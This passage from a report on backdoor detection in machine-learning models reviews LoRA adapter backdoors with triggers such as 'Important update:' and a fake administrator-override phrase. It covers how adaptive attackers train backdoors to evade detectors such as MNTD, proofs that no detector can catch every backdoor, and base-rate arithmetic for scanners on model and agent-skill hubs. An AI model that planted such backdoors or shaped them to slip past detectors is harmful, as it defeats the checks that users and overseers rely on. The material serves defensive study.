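The adapters on the Llama model responded to a different part of the trigger, the opening word "per". On the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases beginning with "per" activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time on average. One of these phrases was "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which was listed as meaningless filler. Many of the phrases happened to begin with "per", so the detector worked by accident.

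The study then tried a second trigger, a phrase claiming that an administrator had authorised an override. Nothing on the list resembled it, and the gap statistic failed entirely. The behavioural test transferred well between base models, but not to a trigger the list did not cover.

### A perfect score on three model families

The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored perfectly on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At first sight, this suggests that a weight detector, unlike the statistic in the RFC study, can work across model families.

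The researchers trained a separate detector for each model family. Each had its own logistic regression, feature scaling and threshold, and learned from 20 features of 500 labelled adapters for that family, 100 of them backdoored. The results show that the method worked for three families when trained separately on each, but the researchers did not test any detector on adapters for a base model it had not trained on.

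The best feature also differed between families. For Llama, a measure of how heavy-tailed the weight changes were had the highest AUROC averaged over the four attention matrices, at 0.98. For Gemma, the best feature was the evenness of the change across directions, at 0.82, and for Qwen it was the share of the change in its strongest direction, at 0.83. In a wider comparison of 2,104 adapters, model family affected these statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. A detector trained on one family would probably need retraining to work on another.

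The test adapters were new, but the backdoored ones used the same two triggers as in training, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters. Each family's test had 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, so even for adapters made this way, the true false alarm rate could be about 6%.

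The adapters were also unusual in that each changed only the attention matrices in layer 21, the layer the detector read. Adapters on public hubs often change many layers and may also change matrices outside the attention mechanism. In the RFC study, which trained adapters of this broader kind, backdoors on the 1.5-billion-parameter model enlarged the changes outside the attention mechanism by about 2% to 3%, and those inside it by about 0.4% to 1.4%. Replacing a backdoored adapter's processing outside the attention mechanism with the clean adapter's cut the attack success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, while doing the same for one of the attention matrices never brought it below 47%. A detector that reads only attention matrices could therefore miss the strongest evidence in a broader adapter, and the perfect scores on single-layer adapters do not measure how often this would happen.

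## What changes when the attacker knows about the detector?

None of the backdoors described so far was built to fool the detector that examined it. Yan and colleagues made a detection rate fall from 100% to 0% by training their backdoored models more heavily, without targeting any detector. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses which detector a company uses and builds the backdoor to evade it.

The attacker has the advantage of moving second. A published detector stays the same until its builders update it, so an attacker can train a model, test it privately against the detector and release it only if it passes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models in a benchmark. If attackers discard every model it flags, it will catch none of the models they release, but its benchmark score will still be 90%. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*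 (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) advises designers to assume that the attacker can adapt to the detector but the detector cannot adapt to the attacker.

When the mix of attacks changes for reasons unrelated to the detector, the average detection rate across attack families, weighted by how common each family is, is a fair summary of performance. An adaptive attacker can choose the family that the detector misses most often, so the lowest detection rate is the one that matters. The attacker can also invent a family that no benchmark contains. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum detection rate against someone who is trying to evade the detector.

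### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2022, a competition separate from TrojAI set builders of detectors against builders of backdoors. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 teams made 1,210 submissions across five tracks, four of them in the primary round. In the detection track, teams received image classifiers labelled as clean or backdoored and had to sort a new set. In two others, every model had a backdoor, and teams had to predict either its target class or the position and shape of its trigger. In the evasive track, teams planted backdoors meant to be hard for existing detectors to recognise. In the fifth track, the final round, teams tried to detect backdoors made by a winning method from the evasive track.

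Each evasive-track team submitted 200 classifiers of handwritten digits, whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on them. MNTD, the learned detector, uses a model's outputs on ten tuned inputs. The other two used the models' accuracy and how specifically they responded to their triggers. A team's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three reached, and the lowest score won. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.94, and the organisers' own harder-to-detect version scored 0.74. The three best teams scored 0.54, 0.53 and 0.49, broadly by training backdoored models to resemble clean ones in whatever the detectors measured.

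MNTD did no better than chance on the winning entries, although the organisers had trained it on models from the same submissions, which gave it labelled examples of the backdoors it had to detect. The results for the other two detectors are less clear, because the scoring rewarded teams for pushing an AUROC below 0.5, and reversing the verdicts of a detector with an AUROC of 0.3 raises it to 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winners still beat the organisers' version after allowing for this.

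For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to train 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored. They also ran three older detectors as baselines: MNTD and two scanners from 2019, Neural Cleanse and ABS.

| Detector | AUROC, detection track | AUROC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MNTD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ABS | 0.63 | 0.49 |
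| Best competing team | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the detection track covered four image datasets and the final round covered only digits. The organisers had also already made the detection-track backdoors harder to find than standard ones.

A company relying on any of the three older detectors would have had almost no protection against the final-round models. Yet two teams perfectly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, and a third scored 0.997. One of the perfect detectors was a neural network that read the weights. The third-placed team, Exness, had won the detection track with simple summary statistics of each layer's weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to catch, and that planting a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights may be hard.

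The detectors' scores fell and then recovered because a different side adapted in each round. In the evasive track, the detectors were already published and the attackers adapted to them. In the final round, the attack was already chosen and the detector builders adapted to it. The competition ended there, so no team could build backdoors against the winning detectors. Like the three older detectors, one that a company has already installed is exposed to attackers who adapt to it.

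The competition was also a small-scale test, and most winning teams used different methods for different datasets. Finding the trigger remained much harder than finding the backdoor. The best team's predicted trigger areas averaged an overlap score of 28%, where 100% is an exact match, compared with 7% for the best older method.

### Hiding part of the detector

Xu and colleagues, who built MNTD, tested it against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the classifier's parameters and the ten inputs. This attacker's models always passed as clean, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success.

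Keeping the parameters secret would stop this attack, but they could leak. Xu and colleagues instead designed a version in which the attacker can know everything about the method except a set of random numbers. For each check, the defender fills the classifier with fresh random numbers, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the ten inputs to suit them. The shadow models take a lot of computation to train but can be reused, and training the original classifier took only about two minutes.

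To test the randomised version, Xu and colleagues had the attacker draw different random numbers, build a detector using the same method, and adapt the backdoored models to evade it. They then ran the defender's detector on those models.

| Task and type of trigger | Plain MNTD, ordinary backdoors | Randomised, ordinary backdoors | Randomised, adapted backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
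| Handwritten digits, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Small photographs, patch | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Small photographs, blended | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands, partial | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity records, partial | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity records, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, phrase | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

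Without an attack, randomising the detector lowers its average score only slightly, but it lowers the score considerably for blended triggers on photographs. Under attack, the average AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.89, so an adapted backdoored model scores below a randomly chosen clean model about one time in nine. All nine scores for the randomised detector fell under attack, and only two were higher than the plain detector's scores on ordinary backdoors, although Xu and colleagues, who report these results, remark that adaptation sometimes made backdoored models easier to detect.

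The experiment covers one way of adapting, on small classifiers, so a more determined attacker might do better. In the 2022 competition, the organisers trained MNTD afresh on each set of submitted models, so the teams could not have known its parameters, yet they still reduced its performance to chance. A defence based on hidden parameters also works only if they stay hidden. If a model hub scanned uploads with the same random numbers each time and returned the scores, an attacker could test models against the hub's own detector.

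More recent detectors have done better in tests by their own builders. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a detector for models that link images and text. Its builders trained 75 backdoored models at each of several strengths of adaptation. The attack success rate stayed above 97.5%, and at one of the settings the detector still caught 97.5% of the backdoored models. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a system that checks each query while the model is in use instead of judging the model beforehand. As the adaptive attackers in its tests made the backdoor harder to detect, the backdoor stopped working. That trade-off would help defenders a great deal if it held generally. But in both cases the people who designed the detector also designed the attack, so the attack's failure is weak evidence about attacks they did not think of.

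### Why no detector can cover every attack

Tests against particular attackers can't settle whether some better detector would stop them all. Pichler and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, none can.

The setting is a game that starts with a fair coin flip. On heads, someone trains a model on N clean examples. On tails, each example instead has probability γ of coming from the attacker's source. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the coin landed heads or tails. Guessing gives an error probability of 1/2. A detector has error α if it is wrong with probability at most α for every permitted pair of clean data and attack. Such a detector is universal because it must work without knowing which attack it faces.

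Pichler and colleagues rule out attacks that barely change the data by requiring the distribution of the attacker's examples to differ from that of clean ones by at least 1 − β in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They also let the detector examine the training data and know the exact distribution of clean data, which makes detection easier. If detection is impossible even then, it is also impossible for a company that has only the finished model.

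The result depends on the size of the input alphabet, the set of all training examples that could possibly occur. If the alphabet is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the alphabet has |X| members, error α is possible only when

N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √( (log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/2α) ).

For a large alphabet, the required number of training examples grows with the square root of |X|.

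A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible records, all equally common in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them and draws all the training data from those, so β is 0.001. Ten of the attacker's records look like ten random records from the full million unless one repeats, which has a probability of about 4%. With 60 records, the probability of a repeat rises to 84%, and a detector that looks for repeats is wrong only about 8% of the time. With a hundred times as many possible records and the same β, the detector would need to see about ten times as many records. A detector that knew which 1,000 records the attacker had picked would need to see only one, and would be wrong about once in 2,000 tries.

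Real data have enormous alphabets. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256<sup>784</sup> possible versions, even before counting labels. Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum N for an error of 10%, with β at 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum training examples, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> |
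| Adult (census records) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Handwritten digits, black and white only | 2<sup>784</sup> | 10<sup>116</sup> |
| Handwritten digits, 256 shades | 256<sup>784</sup> | 10<sup>942</sup> |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 256<sup>3072</sup> | 10<sup>3697</sup> |

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Only the smallest tabular datasets could meet the bound, and meeting it does not guarantee that a detector exists.

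A second theorem gives a guarantee for small alphabets. A universal detector with error α exists if

α > 2|X|·exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² ).

About 27,000 training examples are enough when there are ten possible examples, a tenth of the data comes from the attacker, β is still 0.001 and the error is 10%. With a hundred possible examples, the formula gives 3.8 million. Detection works because a defender with enough data can count how often each possible example occurs and compare the counts with those expected from clean data. The guarantee applies only to a detector that can read the training data, so a company with only the finished model does not have it.

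Pichler and colleagues also built an example in which the attacker knows the detector before choosing the attack. The detector was a standard statistical test applied to 150 training points. They altered about half the points in a way that changed the decisions of a classifier trained on them, but the test result was still not statistically significant (p = 0.24). They call designing universal detectors without considering the attacker "an exercise in futility", but add that published detectors have shown detection can work in specific scenarios.

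### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The theorem about alphabets concerns how much information the data contain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit, in which evidence of a backdoor may exist but no feasible computation can find it.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any customer's loan approved by changing a few minor details in the application. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

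Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n, which acts like the length of a cryptographic key. For every such algorithm A, the difference

| Pr[A(clean model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] |

must shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial in n. A learned detector that runs in a reasonable time is one such algorithm, so its AUROC on these models would be practically 0.5 however many shadow models its builders used.

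Their paper contains two main results, which differ in what the detector may examine:

| What the detector can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model only | A model from any training procedure | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called planted clique, are hard |

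The result for queries is very general and rests on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even someone who can query both the original model and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. But the theorem does not cover someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that such a person may be able to detect the backdoor.

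The result for full access is much stronger against the defender but covers far fewer models. The firm trains the network faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. The bank can train as many honest reference models as it likes and still can't tell whether the model it received has a backdoor. The theorem does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept, although their summary also states, more broadly, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

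Later work covers more kinds of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies pre-trained classifiers with many layers. It reports that an earlier extension covers arbitrary neural networks and language models but relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that some backdoors in deep networks are undetectable even by a detector with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, limits on how sharply the other layers can react, and whole-number inputs. Unlike other backdoors in the literature, this one lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. The theorem does not apply to a typical downloaded language model, because its first layer is trained.

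### What the theorems leave open

A company does not need a detector that works against every attack. Pichler and colleagues' theorem applies only to a detector that must cover all permitted attacks at once. In the example with a million records, knowing the attacker's choice reduced the problem to a single observation. Detecting a particular family of attacks, such as small patches or fixed phrases, is still possible, and many published detectors do it well. The company then has to decide whether an attacker would stay within that family.

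Detection also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant one only through the labels of poisoned examples. The rule that decides which inputs are triggers must then be learnable, because the model learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and recover the rule. This argument doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because their attacker alters the model directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

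Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was too complex to learn, both the models and the reconstruction performed at chance, so the attack failed too. However, recovering a rule is a different task from detecting that a model has one, and a company checking a newly downloaded model has no trigger examples. Kaneko partly addressed the lack of examples by using PICCOLO, a trigger inversion system, to propose likely triggers. This worked well for rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed with ten.

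A defender can also judge inputs one at a time while the model is running. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors of this kind, partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that judging whole models can be impossible. In the paper's game, the attacker knows the detection strategy but must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if the backdoor changes the model's answers on a small enough share of inputs, and that share must be smaller for richer classes of models. With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class of models that is efficiently learnable. For general programs of moderate size, the paper proves that no efficient strategy works, again under cryptographic assumptions.

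Knowing more about the model's history can also help a defender. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* lists what the user of an adapter may have: base weights that a digital fingerprint can confirm as genuine, the adapter's claimed task, and perhaps a clean adapter trained for the same task. Goldwasser and colleagues' result for full access assumes no such history. The reference models in their bank example all start from different random numbers. A fine-tuned model instead starts from the weights of its public base, so a defender can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, as in linear weight classification.

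The subtraction alone is not enough, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that use software tools, compared poisoned models with clean ones trained by the same recipe on the same data minus the poisoned examples. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from the base model's. A company would seldom have such a closely matched clean model, so *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a set of clean fine-tuned models for comparison instead. Its method can often rank a piece of the trigger first among 49,152 vocabulary tokens without running the suspect model.

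Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several comparisons of this kind against attackers who adapted to them. Their best method, which uses the difference in weights, put a word identifying the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. One adaptive attack easily defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activations but did not affect those that compare weights. No single method withstood both this attack and a second adaptive attack.

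## What does a clean verdict tell you about one model?

A detection rate is the share of a large group of backdoored models that a detector flags. A company about to install one downloaded model instead needs to know the chance that this model has a backdoor even though the detector passed it. That chance depends on the detection rate d, the false alarm rate f and the base rate π, the share of models in the real supply that are backdoored.

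### From test scores to a risk

In a large batch, backdoored models that the detector misses make up a share π(1 − d), and clean models that it passes make up a share (1 − π)(1 − f). A model that passed belongs to one of these two groups, so

P(backdoored | passed) = π(1 − d) / [ π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f) ].

For a model that the detector flagged, the same reasoning gives

P(backdoored | flagged) = πd / [ πd + (1 − π)f ].

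Suppose a hub offers 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and so are the expected counts that follow from them:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the models the detector flags are backdoored. A clean verdict looks much more useful, because it cuts the risk of a backdoor roughly twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 0.005%.

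Most of the reassurance, however, comes from the low base rate. A model picked at random from this hub is 99.9% likely to be clean before anyone tests it, so a vendor whose detector passed every model could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of passed models are clean. A fairer measure is how much the verdict changes the odds of a backdoor. A clean verdict multiplies those odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which here is 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20.

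### The same test report, a different risk

Suppose that 60% of the backdoored models belong to an attack family that the detector's builders never saw, and that the detector catches only 10% of those. These figures are also illustrative, though Yan and colleagues measured larger drops after changing only the training intensity. The overall detection rate is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 10% = 44%. The detector misses 5.6 of the 10 backdoored models, so a clean verdict reduces the risk by less than half, to about 0.057%.

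In either case, the builders' test report would list the same 95% detection rate on familiar backdoors and 1% false alarm rate, and both figures could be accurate.

The company could not quickly tell which case it is in by using the detector. It would expect 109 alarms in the first case and 104 in the second, but the number of false alarms typically varies by about 10 by chance. If it investigated every alarm, it would find nine or ten real backdoors in the first case and about four in the second. It would not know that four was a poor result, because it does not know that the hub contains ten.

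The base rate matters just as much, as these illustrative figures show:

| Base rate | Risk after a clean verdict, 95% detection | Risk after a clean verdict, 44% detection | Alarms that are real, 95% detection | Alarms that are real, 44% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.006% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.057% | 9% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.57% | 49% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 5.9% | 91% | 83% |

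The closest thing to a measured base rate is for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular job. People share them on public hubs much as they share models. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. When they reviewed the 157 themselves, they judged only 95 clearly malicious, which lowers the rate to just under 0.1%. Both figures leave out any malicious skills the survey missed.

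A base rate can also change quickly. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) reports that attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to one hub, ClawHub, in a single campaign in early 2026, and that users installed them 247,000 times. Anyone downloading from the hub during that campaign faced a much higher risk than the survey's average suggests.

### How little a small clean set can show

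The reliability of a false alarm rate depends on the clean models used to measure it. Pichler and colleagues remark that published defences rarely report false alarms, and the studies that do often use very few clean models.

If a detector's true false alarm rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

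f<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

With 12 clean models, f<sub>max</sub> is 22%, because a detector with that false alarm rate would have a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. The last column below applies each rate to the 9,990 clean models on the illustrative hub.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | True false alarm rate could be up to (95% bound) | False alarms on the hub at that rate |
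|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2,207 |
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 21% | 2,056 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 581 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The perfect result that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported could come from a scanner whose alarms are nearly all real or from one whose alarms are nearly all false. If 0.1% of models are backdoored, the false alarm rate must be below about 0.095% for at least half the alarms to be real. To show that, a builder would need to test around 3,150 clean models without a false alarm. Reese and colleagues give counts for twelve TrojAI rounds, and the largest had 252 clean models in its test set.

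The same arithmetic applies to missed backdoors, which matter more for a clean verdict. To show that it detects at least 95% of backdoors of one kind, a detector must catch all 59 in a test of 59 backdoored models.

The formula also assumes that the builder fixed the threshold before seeing the clean models, and that those models are independent samples of what people publish. Models from a single training script don't meet the second assumption.

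### Natural trojans

Some clean models are much more likely than others to set off a false alarm. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from data that nobody has tampered with, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid implying that anyone planted them. Their example is an aerial photograph classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could make the classifier mistake a base for a school by building a pitch there.

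TrojAI's test team took each competing team's best detector in a round and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Across the twelve rounds there were 126 such models out of 1,730, or 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% by round. Some of this overlap may be coincidence. If four unrelated detectors each flagged 10% of clean models, at least two of them would flag the same clean model about 5% of the time.

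The misjudged models did share some traits, however. The test team compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random, same-sized groups of clean models. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which was higher for the misjudged models than for other clean models. The organisers had introduced this training partly to reduce false alarms. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset, one of eleven in use, which contained Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Reese and colleagues caution that these patterns did not appear in every round and do not establish a cause. They also have not shown that the misjudged models contain natural trojans.

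The test team looked for trigger-like weaknesses in the eleventh round's traffic-sign classifiers. For each model, a program designed patches to make the model misread a sign. Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike. Small patches on the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, were less reliable. Excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none of the small ones worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time.

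Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. But the eleventh round had only one commonly misjudged clean model out of 108, so it was a poor test of whether natural weaknesses are linked to false alarms. The gap in strength between backdoors and natural weaknesses would also help a detector less against an attacker who settles for a backdoor that works 60% of the time.

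Large triggers are harder to tell apart from natural weaknesses. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that when ABS, a trigger inversion scanner, searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels instead of 400, its false alarms rose to more than 400 out of 552 clean models. If the company limits the search to small triggers, a clean verdict provides no evidence about larger ones.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones, and that scanners designed to find planted backdoors are largely ineffective against them. TrojAI's test team reported a less serious problem, but its finding comes from one round and one kind of patch, so it doesn't refute the 2022 study. If the study is right, a detector can correctly label a model as untampered even though an outsider could still find a working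 trigger for it.

There is hardly any evidence about how common natural trojans are in large language models. Reese and colleagues define them as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in untampered training data, but their experiments examined only how planted triggers change a model's attention. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, some random tokens outperformed planted triggers, which suggests that natural trojans exist in these models too.

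### One scanner, nine judging models

A scanner's false alarm rate can depend heavily on one component. Tencent's open-source AI-Infra-Guard asks a language model to read an agent skill's files and decide whether the skill's behavior matches its stated purpose. This is easier than finding a backdoor in weights, because the evidence is in files the model can read. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports the scanner's results with nine judging models given the same instructions. The false alarm rate ranged from 1.20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.67% with GPT-5.5.

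According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the test set contained 390 malicious or suspicious skills and only 166 normal ones. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates therefore correspond to 2 and 31 false alarms, and the best judge's true rate could be as high as about 3.7%. The table shows five of the nine judges, and its last column applies their scores to an illustrative supply in which one skill in 1,000 is risky.

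| Judging model | Risky skills flagged, of 390 | Normal skills flagged, of 166 | Alarms that were right in the test | Alarms that would be right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 376 | 2 | 99.5% | 7.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 377 | 4 | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 370 | 9 | 97.6% | 1.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 389 | 12 | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 386 | 31 | 92.6% | 0.5% |

Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*, a news article from September 2026, confuses the share of normal skills that a scanner flagged, 18.67%, with the share of flags that were wrong. The article describes nearly one flag in five as a waste of time, but only 7% of the flags in the test were wrong, because 70% of the test skills were risky. In a supply with one risky skill in 1,000, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong.

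The choice of clean items matters too. In Yang and colleagues' test, a scanner from Cisco flagged 17% to 18% of harmless skills when it used a language model. Tencent Zhuque Lab measured 24% for the same scanner, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) measured 67% (40 of 60). The three tests also differed in how they set up the scanner and what they counted as a rejection, which could also explain the different rates.

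Tests can also leave out the hardest clean items. Yang and colleagues excluded skills with honest aims but risky behaviour, and skills whose intent they could not determine, because the scanners don't treat these as separate categories. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, flagged between 7% and 22% of the harmless skills that remained. Yang and colleagues also collected its reports on 84,560 skills from ClawHub, which included recommendations against installing up to 45.8% of the skills. If around 0.16% of those skills were malicious, at most one warning in about 290 would be about a malicious skill.

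### The cost of fewer alarms

If a company receives 100 false alarms for every nine or ten real ones and sends each flagged model to a specialist, the specialist will spend most of their time on clean models. If it repairs flagged models automatically, it may damage clean ones. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a system that raised false alarms on about a quarter of the clean models it checked, 12 in all. Its repairs lowered the accuracy of those models by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Two older repair methods lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average.

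People may also start ignoring a detector that raises many false alarms, as Tencent Zhuque Lab warns happens when a scanner flags many legitimate skills. The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold so that the detector flags fewer models.

Some false alarms can be removed while missing only a few more risky skills. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash instead of GPT-5.5 as the judge for AI-Infra-Guard would have removed 29 of the 31 false alarms, but missed ten more of the 390 risky skills. Reducing false alarms much further can mean missing most malicious skills. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in Yang and colleagues' test, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

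Scanners detect many of the threats they fail to block. Yang and colleagues examined 3,178 missed detections by six scanners. In 660 of them, the scanner had found the malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block the skill. AI-Infra-Guard has a review stage meant to remove false alarms, and in 324 of its 412 misses the judging model had detected the threat but dismissed it.

The illustrative hub shows how a higher threshold affects a clean verdict. We assume that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original threshold gives the rates used earlier. The company then raises the threshold to cut the false alarm rate to a tenth of its original value, and then to a hundredth.

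| False alarms among 9,990 clean models | Detection rate, familiar attacks only | Risk after a clean verdict | Detection rate, 60% unseen attacks | Risk after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.005% | 44% | 0.057% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.019% | 34% | 0.066% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.040% | 24% | 0.076% |

If all attacks are familiar, 86% of alarms are real at the strictest threshold, compared with 9% at the looser one. But the risk that remains after a clean verdict is eight times as high. When 60% of attacks are unfamiliar, a clean verdict at the strictest threshold removes only about a quarter of the original 0.1% risk, because the detector catches 60% of the familiar backdoors but fewer than one in 250 of the unfamiliar ones.

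## Do several detectors, or other safeguards, close the gap?

A company that doubts one detector can run a second and investigate any model that either one flags. How much this helps depends on how often the two detectors miss the same models.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of backdoored models from attack families their builders knew about, and that within those families one detector's misses are independent of the other's. Suppose also that 10% of all backdoored models belong to a family that neither builder has seen, and that both detectors miss all of these. Each detector then misses 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19% of backdoored models. A company that multiplied the two rates would expect the pair to miss 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6%. The pair would actually miss 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, about three times as many.

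The general formula, for detectors with miss rates m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, is

P(both miss) = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + ρ·√( m<sub>1</sub>(1 − m<sub>1</sub>)·m<sub>2</sub>(1 − m<sub>2</sub>) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplying gives the right answer only if ρ is zero. In the example ρ is about 0.47, and the unseen family alone is responsible for it.

Adding more detectors of the same kind soon stops helping, while false alarms keep increasing. The table uses the illustrative hub of 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and an assumed false alarm rate of 1% for each detector, independent of the others.

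| Number of detectors | Backdoored models missed by all | Clean models flagged by at least one | False alarms on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2.0% | 199 |
| 3 | 10.1% | 3.0% | 297 |
| 5 | 10.0% | 4.9% | 490 |

The second detector catches, on average, 0.8 more of the ten backdoored models and adds 99 false alarms. If the company instead investigated only the models that both detectors flag, it would face about one false alarm on the whole hub but miss 27% of the backdoored models.

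### TrojAI's ensembles

TrojAI collected enough detectors to test how well they work in combination. Reese and colleagues report two studies of ensembles, which merge several detectors' scores into one. Both studies reused scores from the competing teams' detectors, counted each submission as a separate detector, and kept only those with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on a round's test set. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69. The test team used the test set to fit the rule for combining scores, then measured the result on the holdout set.

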